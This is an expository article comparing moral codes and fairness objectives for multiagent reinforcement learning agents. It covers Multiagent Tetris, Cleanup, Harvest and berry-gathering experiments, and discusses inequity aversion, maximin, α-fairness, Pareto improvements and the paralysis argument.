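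Xu and colleagues compared this objective with proportional fairness, a rule that engineers first used for sharing capacity in telecommunication networks. Proportional fairness maximises the sum of the logarithms of everyone's payoffs, which is equivalent to maximising their product. Payoffs of 25 and 1 have a higher sum than payoffs of 10 and 10 (26 against 20) but a lower product (25 against 100), so proportional fairness selects 10 and 10. Under this rule, a gain of 1 for somebody who has 2 counts about as much as a gain of 10 for somebody who has 20.

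Proportional fairness also avoids part of the comparison problem. Doubling one agent's payoffs doubles the product for every option, so the ranking of the options stays the same. But it needs a meaningful zero, since the logarithm is defined only for positive numbers. Affinities in Multiagent Tetris can be negative, so a designer would first have to choose a lowest possible level for each agent and measure affinities upwards from it.

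For simple two-player dilemmas, Xu and colleagues calculated how much weight an agent must give its teammate's payoff before mutual cooperation is stable. In the example above, their formula gives a weight of log(5/4) / log(4), or about 0.16. Using plain payoffs instead of logarithms gives 1/3. Logarithms shrink the defector's extra point relative to the cooperator's drop from 4 to 1, so a smaller weight is enough.

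They then trained seven agents in Clean Up, the only environment they used for learning experiments. Each agent had its own neural networks, and episodes lasted 100 steps. The team ate about 40 apples per episode when all agents maximised the plain sum, and about 120 when they all maximised proportional fairness. Under the plain sum, only two of the seven agents learned to harvest, and the others cleaned the river or did nothing.

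Xu and colleagues measured inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone eats the same number of apples. With seven agents, it is 0.71 if two of them split all the apples equally and 0.86 if one eats them all. The coefficient was near 0.8 under the sum and between 0.05 and 0.2 under proportional fairness, across runs with different weights on the teammates' interests.

The results of Mohamed and colleagues agree with theirs on inequality but not on output. In Clean Up, their agents with access to the others' true rewards collected about six times as many apples as selfish ones, but the poorest agent got nothing and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. In Commons Harvest, one agent of seven took about 560 of the team's 657 apples. The other six averaged about 16 each, compared with 30 for agents in a team of seven selfish ones. Combining the same estimates with inequity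 aversion, which penalizes gaps between agents, split the apples in Clean Up much more evenly, with the poorest agent getting 252 of 1,353.

When five agents play the third game, Escape Room, three must pull a lever at the same time, losing 1 point each, so that the other two can leave and earn 10 each. The best possible total is 17. Agents that counted each other's true rewards reached it, but the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode. Taking turns would produce the same total, so judging by the total gives no reason to prefer it.

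Mohamed and colleagues got agents to share the burden by giving each of them a record of every agent's estimated average return over past episodes and discounting the gains of an agent that was ahead. In one group that learned from estimates, the worst-off agent's average rose from −1 to about 0.1, while the total fell from 15.7 to about 13.6. The agents shared the lever but had no way to agree whose turn it was. Exactly three of the five pulled it on the first step in 18% of episodes, which is what independent choices would produce.

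### Why agents learn slowly from a summed reward

The low output that Xu and colleagues found came from their agents' failure to learn what the objective rewarded, not from the objective itself. A team that had maximised its total number of apples could not have ended up with a third of what another team collected under the same conditions. Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to a weak link between an agent's actions and the reward it receives. In reinforcement learning, working out which action deserves credit for a reward is called the credit-assignment problem.

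A single moment in Clean Up shows how the link weakens:

1. Agent 3 stands idle by the river and turns left. At the same moment agent 5, at the other end of the map, eats an apple.
2. Because both agents receive the team's sum, each of them gets 1 point.
3. The learning algorithm makes an action more likely when more reward than expected follows it. Agent 3 therefore becomes slightly more likely to turn left in that place, although the turn had nothing to do with the apple.
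4. On other occasions somebody eats an apple just after agent 3 has turned right, so over many repetitions these accidents cancel out. Until they do, they hide the effects of agent 3's own actions.

The problem grows with the team. If the rewards of seven agents vary equally and independently, their sum has seven times the variance of one agent's reward. An agent then needs about seven times as many attempts to detect an effect of the same size. Its own reward would be a much clearer signal, but it would give no credit for cleaning the river, since the resulting apples may go to somebody else. The sum includes those apples, but they come later, mixed with the rewards from everything else the team has done in the meantime.

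Once two agents have learned to harvest, the other five receive the points whatever they do, so they have little to learn from. Xu and colleagues describe agents trapped in poor policies with fixed roles. Proportional fairness reduces this problem by dividing the learning signal from each agent by the return that agent can expect. If agent 5 expects 20 apples, one more counts for 1/20 in everyone's learning. If agent 3 expects only 1, one more counts in full, so agent 3 can detect when its own actions bring one in.

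The comparison therefore changed both which outcomes count as good and how clearly each agent can see the results of its own actions, so the difference between 40 and 120 apples doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fairness. The runs with different weights suggest that clearer signals mattered. Even under proportional fairness, agents that gave their teammates' interests full weight collected the fewest apples, and those with a weight of 0.7 collected the most.

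The amount of training may also explain part of the disagreement with Mohamed and colleagues. They trained for 5 million steps in Clean Up, while Xu and colleagues stopped at 300,000. The two groups also used different team sizes and episode lengths, and Mohamed and colleagues tuned the weight on the others' rewards instead of using a plain sum. Xu and colleagues suggest repeating the utilitarian runs with stronger learning algorithms.

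One established remedy is to reward an agent for the difference it makes. The designer takes the team's result and subtracts the result the team would have had if that agent had done something else, such as standing still. Suppose the team ate five apples. If it would still have eaten five had agent 3 stood still instead of turning left, agent 3 gets 0. If it would have eaten only four had agent 5 stood still, agent 5 gets 1. Estimating what would have happened is difficult and requires either a good simulator or another learned model.

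Global morality in Multiagent Tetris already judges a move by a difference of this kind, comparing the team's total after the move with its total just before. Only one agent acts at a time and the moral code counts only immediate effects, so any change in the total comes from that agent's move. A trainer who knows the preference table can calculate the verdict exactly, and the agent receives it for the move it has just made.

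## Relative morality and rules that limit inequality

The relative code of Alkoby and colleagues allows damage smaller than the mover's own gain (clause i) or smaller than the mover's own loss (clause ii). Both clauses compare changes in points, not how many points the two agents already have, so a team can follow the code while one member falls further and further behind. Researchers have built other rules for learning agents that do respond to such a gap, and their experiments give some evidence of what teams give up for equality.

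### What each clause could be for

Clause (i) compares one person's gain with another's loss. Suppose a traveller whose train is about to leave asks to go to the front of the ticket queue. The next person would lose a minute and she would save an hour, so most people would let her through. Alkoby and colleagues explain the clause as permission "to sacrifice a small amount for a significant gain". Their rule is looser, because the gain only has to exceed the loss. If agent 1's green block touches two red blocks and one blue one, agent 1 gains 4 points and agent 2 loses 3, and the clause permits the move. A designer who wanted a stricter rule could require the gain to be at least three times the loss. Agent 2 could then no longer create a single red-blue pair, which earns it 2 points and takes 1 from agent 1.

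The traveller also asks first, and the next person can refuse, but clause (i) requires neither consent nor compensation. With two players, the clause is the same as the global test except that it leaves out the tie, so it is open to the same objection, that one member may bear the loss every time.

Clause (ii) rests on a different idea, that nobody should impose more on others than they bear themselves. A manager who gives up a large part of her own pay is in a better position to ask her staff to give up a small part of theirs. Such a sacrifice needs a purpose. In Multiagent Tetris, that purpose is the joint goal, since only a move that clears a row can lower both affinities at once. The clause lets an agent give up some of its teammate's points to clear a row if it gives up more of its own.

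The condition also works as a safeguard among people, because most people avoid hurting themselves without good reason. Somebody who accepts the larger loss therefore probably has one. The players in Multiagent Tetris never try to raise their own affinity, so a loss does not deter them and the condition does not work as a safeguard.

Clause (ii) also has the awkward consequence that an agent can make a harmful move permissible by choosing a version that hurts itself badly enough. Suppose agent 2 can clear the same row in two ways. The first removes, on balance, one green-blue pair, so agent 2 loses 1 point and agent 1 loses 2. The second removes two green-blue pairs and two red-blue pairs, so agent 2 loses 6 points and agent 1 again loses 2. Relative morality forbids the first move and permits the second, although the second is worse for agent 2 and no better for agent 1.

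### Thirty points apart

Suppose both agents start at 0 and agent 2 creates ten red-blue pairs, one at a time. Each pair gives agent 2 2 points and takes 1 from agent 1, so clause (i) permits all ten. Agent 2 ends at +20 and agent 1 at −10, 30 points apart. The opposite move for agent 1 is to create a red-green pair, which gives it 1 point and takes 2 from agent 2. Ten of those would bring both agents back to 0, but relative morality forbids each one, whatever the score, because the damage is larger than the gain.

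The code does leave some ways to close the gap:

- Agent 2 may repay agent 1 by creating red-green pairs itself, which global morality forbids. Relative morality never requires it to.
- Either agent may create green-blue pairs. Each narrows the gap by 1 point, so closing it takes thirty.
- Agent 1 may add red-green pairs if the same move also adds enough green-blue ones. There must be fewer than three red-green pairs for every green-blue pair. The move that gains agent 1 four points and costs agent 2 three narrows the gap by 7.

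Agent 2 doesn't have to combine its red-blue pairs with anything.

Alkoby and colleagues trained agents with effectiveness and permissibility merged into one signal, and those agents broke relative morality in 17.58% of their moves. Better obedience would not prevent the drift, however, because the members of a team that never broke the rule could still end up 30 points apart.

A moral code could limit the gap directly, for example by forbidding any damaging move that left the mover more than 10 points ahead. If the agents started equal, agent 2 could create three red-blue pairs, for a gap of 9, but not a fourth. The trainer would have to keep a running total of both affinities. The two scales would also need a common zero point, because the rule depends on who is ahead, whereas clause (i) needs only a common unit.

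### Counting the gap as a cost

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the best-known formula for inequity aversion in 1999, and Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted it for learning agents. In a group of N players, player i has the utility

U_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

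Here r_i is the player's own payoff, and each sum runs over all the other players. The first deduction, weighted by α, grows with the lead that others have over player i. The second, weighted by β, grows with player i's own lead. Dividing by N − 1 averages over the other players, so the formula specifies how to count several teammates at once, which relative morality does not. Fehr and Schmidt argued that α is larger than β, meaning that people mind being behind more than being ahead. Hughes and colleagues describe the evidence for this as mixed.

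When two players have equal payoffs and one makes a move that raises its own payoff by x and lowers the other's by d, the mover ends up x + d ahead, and its utility changes by x − β(x + d). It accepts the move if β is at most x/(x + d). At β = 1/2, it accepts if x is at least d, which matches clause (i) except that clause (i) forbids the move when x = d. Agent 2 accepts a red-blue pair if β is at most 2/3, and agent 1 accepts a red-green pair if β is at most 1/3. For any β above 1/3 and up to 2/3, agent 2 therefore accepts its pair and agent 1 rejects its pair, as under relative morality.

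Relative morality and rules that limit inequality give different verdicts once the agents' scores are unequal. Let β be 1/2 for both agents and α any positive number. Agent 2 creates a red-blue pair and goes 3 points ahead. Agent 1 then accepts a red-green pair, which it would have refused if the scores were equal, because the pair brings it 1 point and removes a gap of 3, raising its utility by 1 + 3α. Both agents are back at 0. If these are the only two pairs on offer and each agent looks one move ahead, the gap alternates between 0 and 3. Relative morality forbids agent 1's reply, so ten such moves by agent 2 lead to a gap of 30.

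Clause (ii) has no counterpart in the formula. When payoffs start equal, a player with these preferences refuses every move that hurts both sides. If it is far enough behind, it may accept a mutual loss, but only one in which the other player loses more, since that narrows the gap. Clause (ii) instead permits mutual losses in which the mover loses more than its teammate. A player that is ahead would accept such a loss only if β were above 1, meaning that it would give up more than a point to shrink its lead by a point.

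Strong envy can rule out moves that benefit everyone. A green-blue pair gives agent 1 two points and agent 2 one point. If the two agents start with equal scores, the pair changes agent 2's utility by 1 − α, so agent 2 refuses it when α is above 1. All four moral codes permit the pair.

### Guilt and envy in learning agents

The Fehr-Schmidt formula compares final payoffs, but agents in a long game receive rewards at different moments. If one agent eats an apple at step 7 and another at step 8, a comparison at each step would find inequality twice. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent j a smoothed reward, e_j, which they updated at every step t:

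e_j(t) = γλ × e_j(t − 1) + r_j(t)

The factor γλ is the learner's discount factor γ times an adjustable setting λ. If γλ were 0.9, an apple would count as 1 when eaten, 0.9 one step later and about 0.35 after ten steps. An agent's own reward enters its utility as before, but the two deductions are calculated by comparing smoothed rewards. Every agent can see everyone's smoothed reward.

Smoothing makes old gaps fade, so an agent that got far ahead long ago faces no penalty if everyone has eaten at the same rate since. The agents are therefore averse to recent inequality more than to unequal totals. A small β can also have a large effect, because one apple keeps adding to the lead at later steps. With γλ at 0.9, its contributions add up to 10, so an agent that stays ahead of all the others would lose a total of 10β per apple. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with β = 0.05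 and α = 5. If γλ were 0.9, that β would subtract half a point per apple.

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest, the two apple games that Mohamed and colleagues later used. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point to fire a beam that makes another agent lose 50. They tested each half of the formula separately. One half is aversion to being ahead, a simple model of guilt, and the other is aversion to being behind, a simple model of envy.

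| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt (averse to being ahead) | large improvement over selfish agents; two of the five clean consistently | small improvement |
| Envy (averse to being behind) | no improvement | large improvement, even with one such agent among five |

In Cleanup, a guilt-averse agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because cleaning makes apples grow for the others. Envy gives an agent no such incentive to clean. In Harvest, agents have to limit how many apples they take, and envious agents enforced this by fining those that took too many. The fines protected the apples but destroyed a lot of reward, and Hughes and colleagues call the resulting cooperation "grossly inefficient".

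If game points were affinity, only permissive morality would permit the fines. The damage of 50 is larger than the mover's loss of 1, so clause (ii) does not apply. Envious agents also destroyed wealth in a simpler test with two agents in separate rooms. The right-hand agent had half as many apples and a button that removed all its neighbour's uncollected apples. Pressing it brought no reward, and selfish agents left it alone, but envious ones pressed it. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality: a rule based only on the gap can approve a change that makes one person worse off and nobody better off.

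Guilt avoids that waste but works only if enough other agents cooperate, as a calculation in the paper's appendix shows. In a large group, let a cooperator earn c in the short term and a defector the larger amount d, and let p be the share of cooperators. The average payoff is d − p(d − c), so a defector earns p(d − c) more than average. If guilt has weight w, it lowers the defector's utility by wp(d − c), and cooperating becomes the better choice once wp is greater than 1. With w = 2, more than half the group must already cooperate. If w is 1 or less, defecting is never the worse choice, however many others cooperate. In the experiments, guilt also worked only when a large part of the group had it, and Hughes and colleagues concede that others can easily exploit guilty agents.

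Whether a preference for equality itself helped is less certain. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty for being ahead in Cleanup, its benefit disappeared, and the same happened when they delayed the penalty for being behind in Harvest. They conclude that inequity aversion helps mainly by giving agents early feedback. A selfish act brings its reward at once but harms the group much later, so it is hard for a learning algorithm to link the harm to the act. The penalty for inequality arrives at about the same time as the act.

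### Protecting whoever has least

A rule can also aim to make the smallest share as large as possible, regardless of the gap. This is the maximin principle associated with John Rawls. For the agents at −10 and +20, maximin would approve agent 1's red-green pair because it raises the poorer agent to −9. It would disapprove of another red-blue pair because that lowers the same agent to −11. Relative morality gives the opposite verdict on both pairs.

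Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, built maximin into agents they call RAWL·E. A module compares the lowest well-being in the group before and after each action. It adds a bonus to the agent's reward if the minimum has risen and a penalty if it has fallen. In their experiments, a stricter form of the penalty also took 0.4 from an agent that could have raised the minimum but chose another action. This makes helping a duty, whereas none of the four moral codes requires an agent to help a poorer teammate.

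Four agents gathered berries in a small grid world, and each could eat a berry, carry it or throw it to another agent. In the version with published results in the main paper, every agent had its own allotment and some allotments grew more berries than others. Well-being combined an agent's health with the berries it carried. The comparison group consisted of ordinary learners that also earned a reward for throwing berries. Averages over 2,000 test episodes were:

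| | Ordinary learners | RAWL·E agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Berries eaten, total | 18.94 | 20.60 |

The differences in well-being were statistically significant, but the difference in berries eaten was not. RAWL·E agents also learned more sharing habits. A typical one was to throw a berry when the agent's own health was high and a neighbour's well-being was low.

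Some of this may not come from maximin. To keep total rewards comparable, Woodgate and colleagues gave RAWL·E agents a reward of 0.8 instead of 1 for finding or eating a berry, but kept the reward for throwing one at 0.5. This made throwing more attractive relative to eating, even without the bonus. The ordinary learners also were not instructed to raise the total, so the experiment does not compare maximin with a utilitarian rule.

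*Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2025) does make that comparison. In its method, PriENE, an agent judges each action by three principles: whether it raised the total, whether it raised the minimum, and whether it brought everyone closer to the average. The agent adds the mean of the three verdicts to its ordinary reward, which represents self-interest. Agent 2's first red-blue pair raises the total but fails the other two tests, so the mean is negative. Agent 1's red-green pair at −10 and +20 fails only the test of the total, so the mean is positive.

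In the test, each agent could collect berries of one colour only, and some colours were more plentiful than others. Woodgate and Ajmeri compared groups that followed the combined rule with groups that followed one principle each, over 1,000 episodes of up to 200 steps:

| Principle | Gini coefficient | Smallest share | Total berries | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest only | 0.43 | 2.06 | 69.12 | 95.08 |
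| Highest total | 0.48 | 1.96 | 77.14 | 100.55 |
| Highest minimum | 0.42 | 2.09 | 79.51 | 106.20 |
| Equal shares | 0.38 | 3.23 | 65.82 | 94.83 |
| Combined (PriENE) | 0.37 | 2.81 | 78.64 | 106.85 |

The agents that aimed at the highest minimum (maximin) hardly raised it above the level of selfish agents, and they gathered more in total than the agents that aimed at the total. Rewarding agents according to a principle evidently does not guarantee the outcome it aims for. Longer survival explains part of the ranking by total berries, because an episode runs until every agent has died or the time is up. Dividing average berries by average episode length puts the agents that aimed at the total first, with 0.77 berries per step, against 0.75 for maximin, 0.74 for the combined rule and 0.69 for equal shares. Woodgate and Ajmeri call the results preliminary and report no significance tests, so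 the small differences may be due to chance.

### Fairness as an adjustable exponent

Network engineers use a family of objectives called α-fairness, which ranges from the sum of payoffs to the minimum. We call its parameter k to distinguish it from the weight on envy. The objective adds up x^(1−k)/(1−k), or log x if k is 1, over all agents, where x is an agent's payoff. At k = 0 this is the plain sum, at k = 1 it is proportional fairness, and as k grows without limit only the smallest payoff matters.

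The exponent determines how much one more apple counts for agents at different levels. Compare an agent that expects 2 apples with one that expects 20:

| k | Weight of an apple for the poorer agent, relative to the richer one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | about 3 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 1.5 | about 32 |

Clause (i) corresponds to the first row, because it weighs a point the same whoever receives it.

In *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues combined this objective with a learning method in which agents update their policies one after another, in random order. Each update takes into account those already made in the same round and can change the policy only slightly. For an idealised version of the method, Xu and colleagues prove that the objective never falls from one round to the next and that learning settles where no agent can raise it by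 changing only its own policy. The proof covers only games with positive rewards, so it excludes affinities below 0.

Xu and colleagues tested exponents of k = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in CleanUp and Common Harvest against the same learning methods trained on the plain sum. The fair agents shared apples more equally in both games, and collected slightly more of them in Common Harvest but barely more in CleanUp. Higher exponents mostly led to fairer results, though not in every run. Above 1, learning became unstable because the objective gives almost no weight to agents that are doing well. Everyone's learning then depends on the worst learner, and if that agent stops exploring, the whole group suffers. The shaded bands on the learning curves show variation over time within a curve, so a slight lead could be an accident of one run.

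Other designers include the Gini coefficient in the objective as a measure of inequality, or constrain it to stay below an upper bound. Xu and colleagues find such constraints easy to interpret but hard to carry over from one task to another. One reason is that the coefficient cannot exceed 1 when all payoffs are 0 or more, but it can when some are negative. In multiagent Tetris, for example, affinities of −10 and +20 give a Gini coefficient of 1.5.

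A related formula separates two motives that α-fairness combines. It comes from Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, a paper that the group prepared for a 2022 conference and posted online in July 2026. With two agents, each one's utility is

u = (s × own^ρ + (1 − s) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight s measures selfishness, and ρ measures tolerance of inequality. When s = 1/2 and ρ = 1, the utility is a plain average, so payoffs of 9 and 1 give a utility of 5, while payoffs of 4 and 4 give 4. At ρ = 0.5, both pairs give 4. As ρ approaches 0, the utility of the unequal pair falls to 3, below the equal pair's 4. Wei and colleagues write that agents with ρ = 0 ignore inequality, but by their formula this happens at ρ = 1. For equal weights, ρ is the same as 1 − k in α-fairness.

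Their agents apply the formula to the rewards that follow an action, whereas those of Hughes and colleagues look back at rewards already received. Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a harder Cleanup, in which the cleaning beam fails half the time, with s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. They ran each method ten times for 50,000 episodes:

| Each agent's objective | Points per episode, both agents | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Richer agent's average share |
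|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 310 | 9 of 10 | about 62% |
| Sum of both rewards | 180 | 0 of 10 | about 97% |
| Inequity aversion | 140 | 2 of 10 | about 70% |
| Own reward only | 120 | 0 of 10 | about 83% |

Pairs trained on the sum cleaned almost as much as pairs trained on altruism and fairness, but one agent did all the cleaning and the other ate nearly all the apples. In further runs that separated the two motives, lower selfishness made the agents clean more, while a lower ρ didn't change the amount of cleaning but made the agents split the work and the apples more evenly. When selfishness was very low, equality fell sharply again.

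In Harvest, with s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.6, the new agents earned 720 points per episode, against 580 for the sum, 490 for selfish agents and 430 for inequity aversion. Fairness explained little of this advantage. Selfish agents were the most equal, because both took apples quickly until hardly any were left. Changing ρ from 1 to −1 made no significant difference, whereas lower selfishness kept the apples from running out. These figures come from a single random seed per method. They also conflict with Hughes and colleagues' finding that inequity aversion helps in Harvest, though the earlier experiments had five agents and a different learning algorithm.

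### What equality costs the team

Economists often assume a trade-off between fairness and efficiency. Beating selfish agents is no test of it, because selfish agents do badly in these games for other reasons. The relevant comparison is with agents that pursue the total:

| Fair rule | Setting | Total, compared with agents that pursue the sum | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (Woodgate and Ajmeri) | berries | 15% lower | more equal |
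| Maximin (Woodgate and Ajmeri) | berries | 3% higher | more equal |
| Combined principles (Woodgate and Ajmeri) | berries | 2% higher | more equal |
| α-fairness (Xu and colleagues) | Common Harvest | slightly higher | more equal |
| α-fairness (Xu and colleagues) | CleanUp | about the same or slightly higher | more equal |
| Altruism and fairness (Wei and colleagues) | Cleanup | 72% higher | more equal |
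| Altruism and fairness (Wei and colleagues) | Harvest | 24% higher | more equal |

Only the rule of equal shares reduced what the team collected. Where fair agents collected more, the agents trained on the sum had again failed to learn to maximize it. The results of Xu and colleagues fit this explanation, because the large lead of proportional fairness in their earlier Clean Up experiments almost disappeared with the stronger learning methods of June 2026. The implementations differ, so the two comparisons are not exact repetitions.

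The experiments therefore show that a fair objective can be easier to learn from than the sum of the agents' rewards. Once a team has learned its task perfectly, whether equality reduces the total reward depends on the game. In Escape Room it does not, because agents lose nothing by taking turns at the lever.

In Multiagent Tetris, limiting inequality lowers the team's total score, and the preference table shows by how much. Suppose a team can create four mixed pairs of any kind. Four green-blue pairs produce the highest total, 12 points, of which agent 1 gets 8 and agent 2 gets 4. Three green-blue pairs and one red-blue pair give each agent 5 points, for a total of 10. Under maximin, the second board is better because the poorer agent has 5 points instead of 4, even though the team's total is 2 points lower. Relative morality permits every move on the way to either board.

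## Simple morality: never make a teammate worse off

Global and relative morality both let an agent harm a teammate, depending on the points at stake, but simple morality never does. Under the rule of Alkoby and colleagues, an agent may not make a move that clears four rows if a teammate would lose even one point.

To apply the rule, a trainer only needs to know whether each teammate finds the board better, worse or the same after a move, not how many points it gains or loses. Exaggerating a loss is useless, since a reported loss of 1 blocks a move just as a reported loss of 100 does. But a teammate can still lie about whether a move harms it, and can steer the whole team by calling every move harmful except its favourite.

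Simple morality forbids any move that makes a teammate worse off, however much the rest of the team would gain. If agent 2 drops a long blue block where it touches five red squares and two green ones, agent 2 gains 12 points and agent 1 loses 1. The rule forbids this move, even though it would raise the team's total by 11 points. It also ignores the mover's own losses, so an agent may give up 10 points even if a teammate gains only 1 or nobody gains anything.

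This is where the code differs from a better-known standard. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement, after Vilfredo Pareto, if at least one person gains and nobody loses. "Nobody" includes the person who makes the change:

| Change for mover, teammate | Pareto improvement? | Simple morality |
|---|---|---|
| +2, +1 | yes | permits |
| 0, 0 | no | permits |
| −2, +1 | no | permits |
| −2, 0 | no | permits |
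| +2, −1 | no | forbids |

The difference would rarely matter among people, because most people look after themselves. The agents in Multiagent Tetris do not look after themselves, so nothing stops them from wasting their own affinity.

If every member follows the code, an agent's affinity can fall only through its own moves. A teammate cannot lower agent 1's affinity to −20 one red-blue pair at a time, as it could under global morality. The code also protects agents who are already ahead. With agent 1 at −10 and agent 2 at +20, agent 1 may not create a red-green pair, because that would lower agent 2's affinity. Amartya Sen criticized the Pareto standard for the same reason. A society can meet it with some people in misery and others in luxury, as long as nothing can help the poor without making the rich worse off.

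### Mill's principle and Nozick's side constraints

Simple morality resembles John Stuart Mill's harm principle but is broader, because it makes no exception for fair competition. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others, but he did not think harm always justified interference. Somebody who wins a competitive examination or succeeds in an overcrowded profession profits from other people's disappointment, and Mill held that the losers have no right to be spared it.

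Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) offers the closer match. Nozick distinguished a goal, such as minimising rights violations, from a side constraint, which forbids each agent from violating rights itself. Suppose a small damaging move by agent 1 would stop a third player from doing five times as much damage on the next turn. If the team's goal were to minimise damage, agent 1 should make the move. Simple morality forbids the move, so it is a side constraint.

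Nozick's constraints, however, protect rights over one's body and property, so a shopkeeper who draws away a rival's customers violates none of them. He also accepted that consent can permit an act a constraint would otherwise forbid, and he left open whether a constraint should give way to prevent a catastrophe. Simple morality protects every preference a teammate has, down to which colours it likes side by side, and has no exceptions. This is workable for two players but leaves very little room to act in a larger team.

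### Larger teams

Suppose a move has a 30% chance of harming each teammate, independently of the others. With one teammate, the move is permissible 70% of the time. With four, it is permissible only if all four are unharmed, which happens about 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

An agent usually has several moves to choose from, so the more important number is how often all of them fail. Take the median of 17 placements for a Tetris piece. If each passes or fails independently, the chance that none passes with four teammates is 0.76 multiplied by itself 17 times, which is about 1%. The last column below shows global morality for comparison, assuming that every teammate either gains 1 point or loses 1 and that the mover's own affinity does not change:

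| Teammates | Simple morality permits a given move | No placement out of 17 is permissible under simple morality | Global morality permits a given move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | almost never | 70% |
| 4 | 24% | 1% | 92% |
| 9 | 4% | 50% | 90% |
| 19 | 0.1% | 98% | 97% |

Under global morality, the winners in a large team outvote the losers. Under simple morality, each new member brings another veto.

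Real tastes are not independent. If all nine teammates liked the same colours, a move would damage all of them or none, and the agent would keep its 70%. But two teammates with exactly opposite tastes rule out every move that either of them notices. Placements are not independent either. If a red block has to land on an entirely green surface and one contact is bad, the rest are bad too, so an agent can run out of permissible moves more often than the table suggests, even on a small team.

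### When every move hurts somebody

Alkoby and colleagues assume that every state offers a permissible move and that an agent that has learned its team's code will always choose one, so only faulty learning can lead it to break the code. These assumptions are mostly harmless with two players, but with ten, by the figures above, they would fail in about half of all states. The design doesn't specify what an agent should do when it has no permissible move.

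Refusing to act is one answer, but not every task allows it. In Tetris, for example, the block still lands somewhere if the agent does nothing.

Another option is to pick the least harmful move, but that depends on how harm is measured. Suppose one placement takes 10 points from a single teammate and another takes 1 point from each of three. The first is better if the agent counts the teammates it harms, which requires knowing only whether each one is worse off. The second is better if the agent adds up the losses, but this requires measuring them on a common scale, which simple morality otherwise doesn't need.

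The same problem arises in research on the side effects of AI systems. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, give the example of a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians when it drives through puddles. If every road to the destination has puddles, the car cannot both arrive and keep everybody dry. In their approach, the agent first works out how well it could do its task if it ignored side effects. It then looks for the least harmful plan that falls short of that performance by no more than a fixed amount, called the slack. If the fastest route takes 20 minutes and the slack is 5, the car takes the route with the least splashing among those of up to 25 minutes.

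Such an agent always has something to do, but it puts completing the task ahead of avoiding harm, which reverses the order in simple morality. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider their method unsuitable where side effects threaten safety. A team that wanted to keep simple morality's order could apply the slack to harm instead. It would find the placement that does the least damage, allow a point or two more than that, and choose the most effective placement within the limit.

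### The paralysis argument

The philosophers William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen have pushed the worry about running out of permissible actions as far as it will go. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, start from a constraint much weaker than simple morality. As Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, describes it, the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against merely allowing harm, if everything else is equal. They add that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons for benefiting them by the same amount. From there the argument runs:

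1. Almost any action affects who will be born. A drive to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day, and a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg.
2. The people who exist as a result will drive cars and have children of their own. Some will cause fatal accidents that would not otherwise have happened, and others will prevent some. Over the centuries both numbers may run into the thousands or more.
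3. The driver has no reason to expect more deaths than rescues, or the reverse.
4. By driving, the driver brings about the deaths as well as the rescues, and the deaths count for more. By staying at home, the driver merely allows whatever deaths and rescues then occur.
5. Staying at home is therefore better, and so is doing as little as possible in general.

Suppose, for illustration, that a death one causes counts twice as much as a life one saves, while deaths and rescues one merely allows count equally. If driving to buy milk causes 100 deaths and saves 100 lives, it scores 100 − 200 = −100, while staying at home scores 0. The benefit of having milk is too small to make up the difference, which grows with the number of people affected.

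MacAskill and Mogensen regard the conclusion as absurd and take it as a reason to doubt the assumptions. For simple morality, the conclusion follows without any weights, since one injured person is enough to rule out an action. The Tetris agents avoid this problem because their codes count only immediate effects on a fixed list of teammates. If the trainer also counted effects many turns later, or effects on outsiders, hardly any move would be allowed.

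Defenders of constraints have several replies. One is to disregard effects that nobody could foresee, for instance by ignoring any harm whose probability falls below some threshold. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the example of a button that might kill one person, with a probability just below the threshold. If the button might instead kill a million people with the same probability, anybody would think again before pressing it. The threshold therefore has to depend on how much is at stake, and then a huge number of improbable harms counts again.

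A threshold can also apply to benefits. Many philosophers hold that one may break a constraint when doing so brings enough good, such as damaging a fence to save a town. This wouldn't justify the trip to the supermarket, which brings no comparable good, but it would help a team. If gains ten times as large as the damage justified a move, agent 2 could place its long blue block. The drawback is that somebody again has to compare agent 2's points with agent 1's.

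Consent and compensation are also more useful to a team than to the driver. Nobody can ask or repay people who will be born in 200 years, but agent 2 could ask agent 1 before creating a red-blue pair. Agent 2 could also create a green-blue pair later, which would leave agent 1 a point better off overall. Applying a rule that required full compensation would mean knowing how many points agent 1 wants in return for losing one, but not how agent 1's points compare with agent 2's. Under simple morality, consent makes no difference, and compensation matters only if it comes in the same move as the loss, because the move then leaves the teammate no worse off.

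A further objection is that the code does not count compensation that arrives too late. Nozick asked why a society should not permit every harm for which the victim is fully compensated, and part of his answer was that people would live in fear of being harmed. That fear does not arise in a team of programs, so the case for allowing delayed compensation is stronger there.

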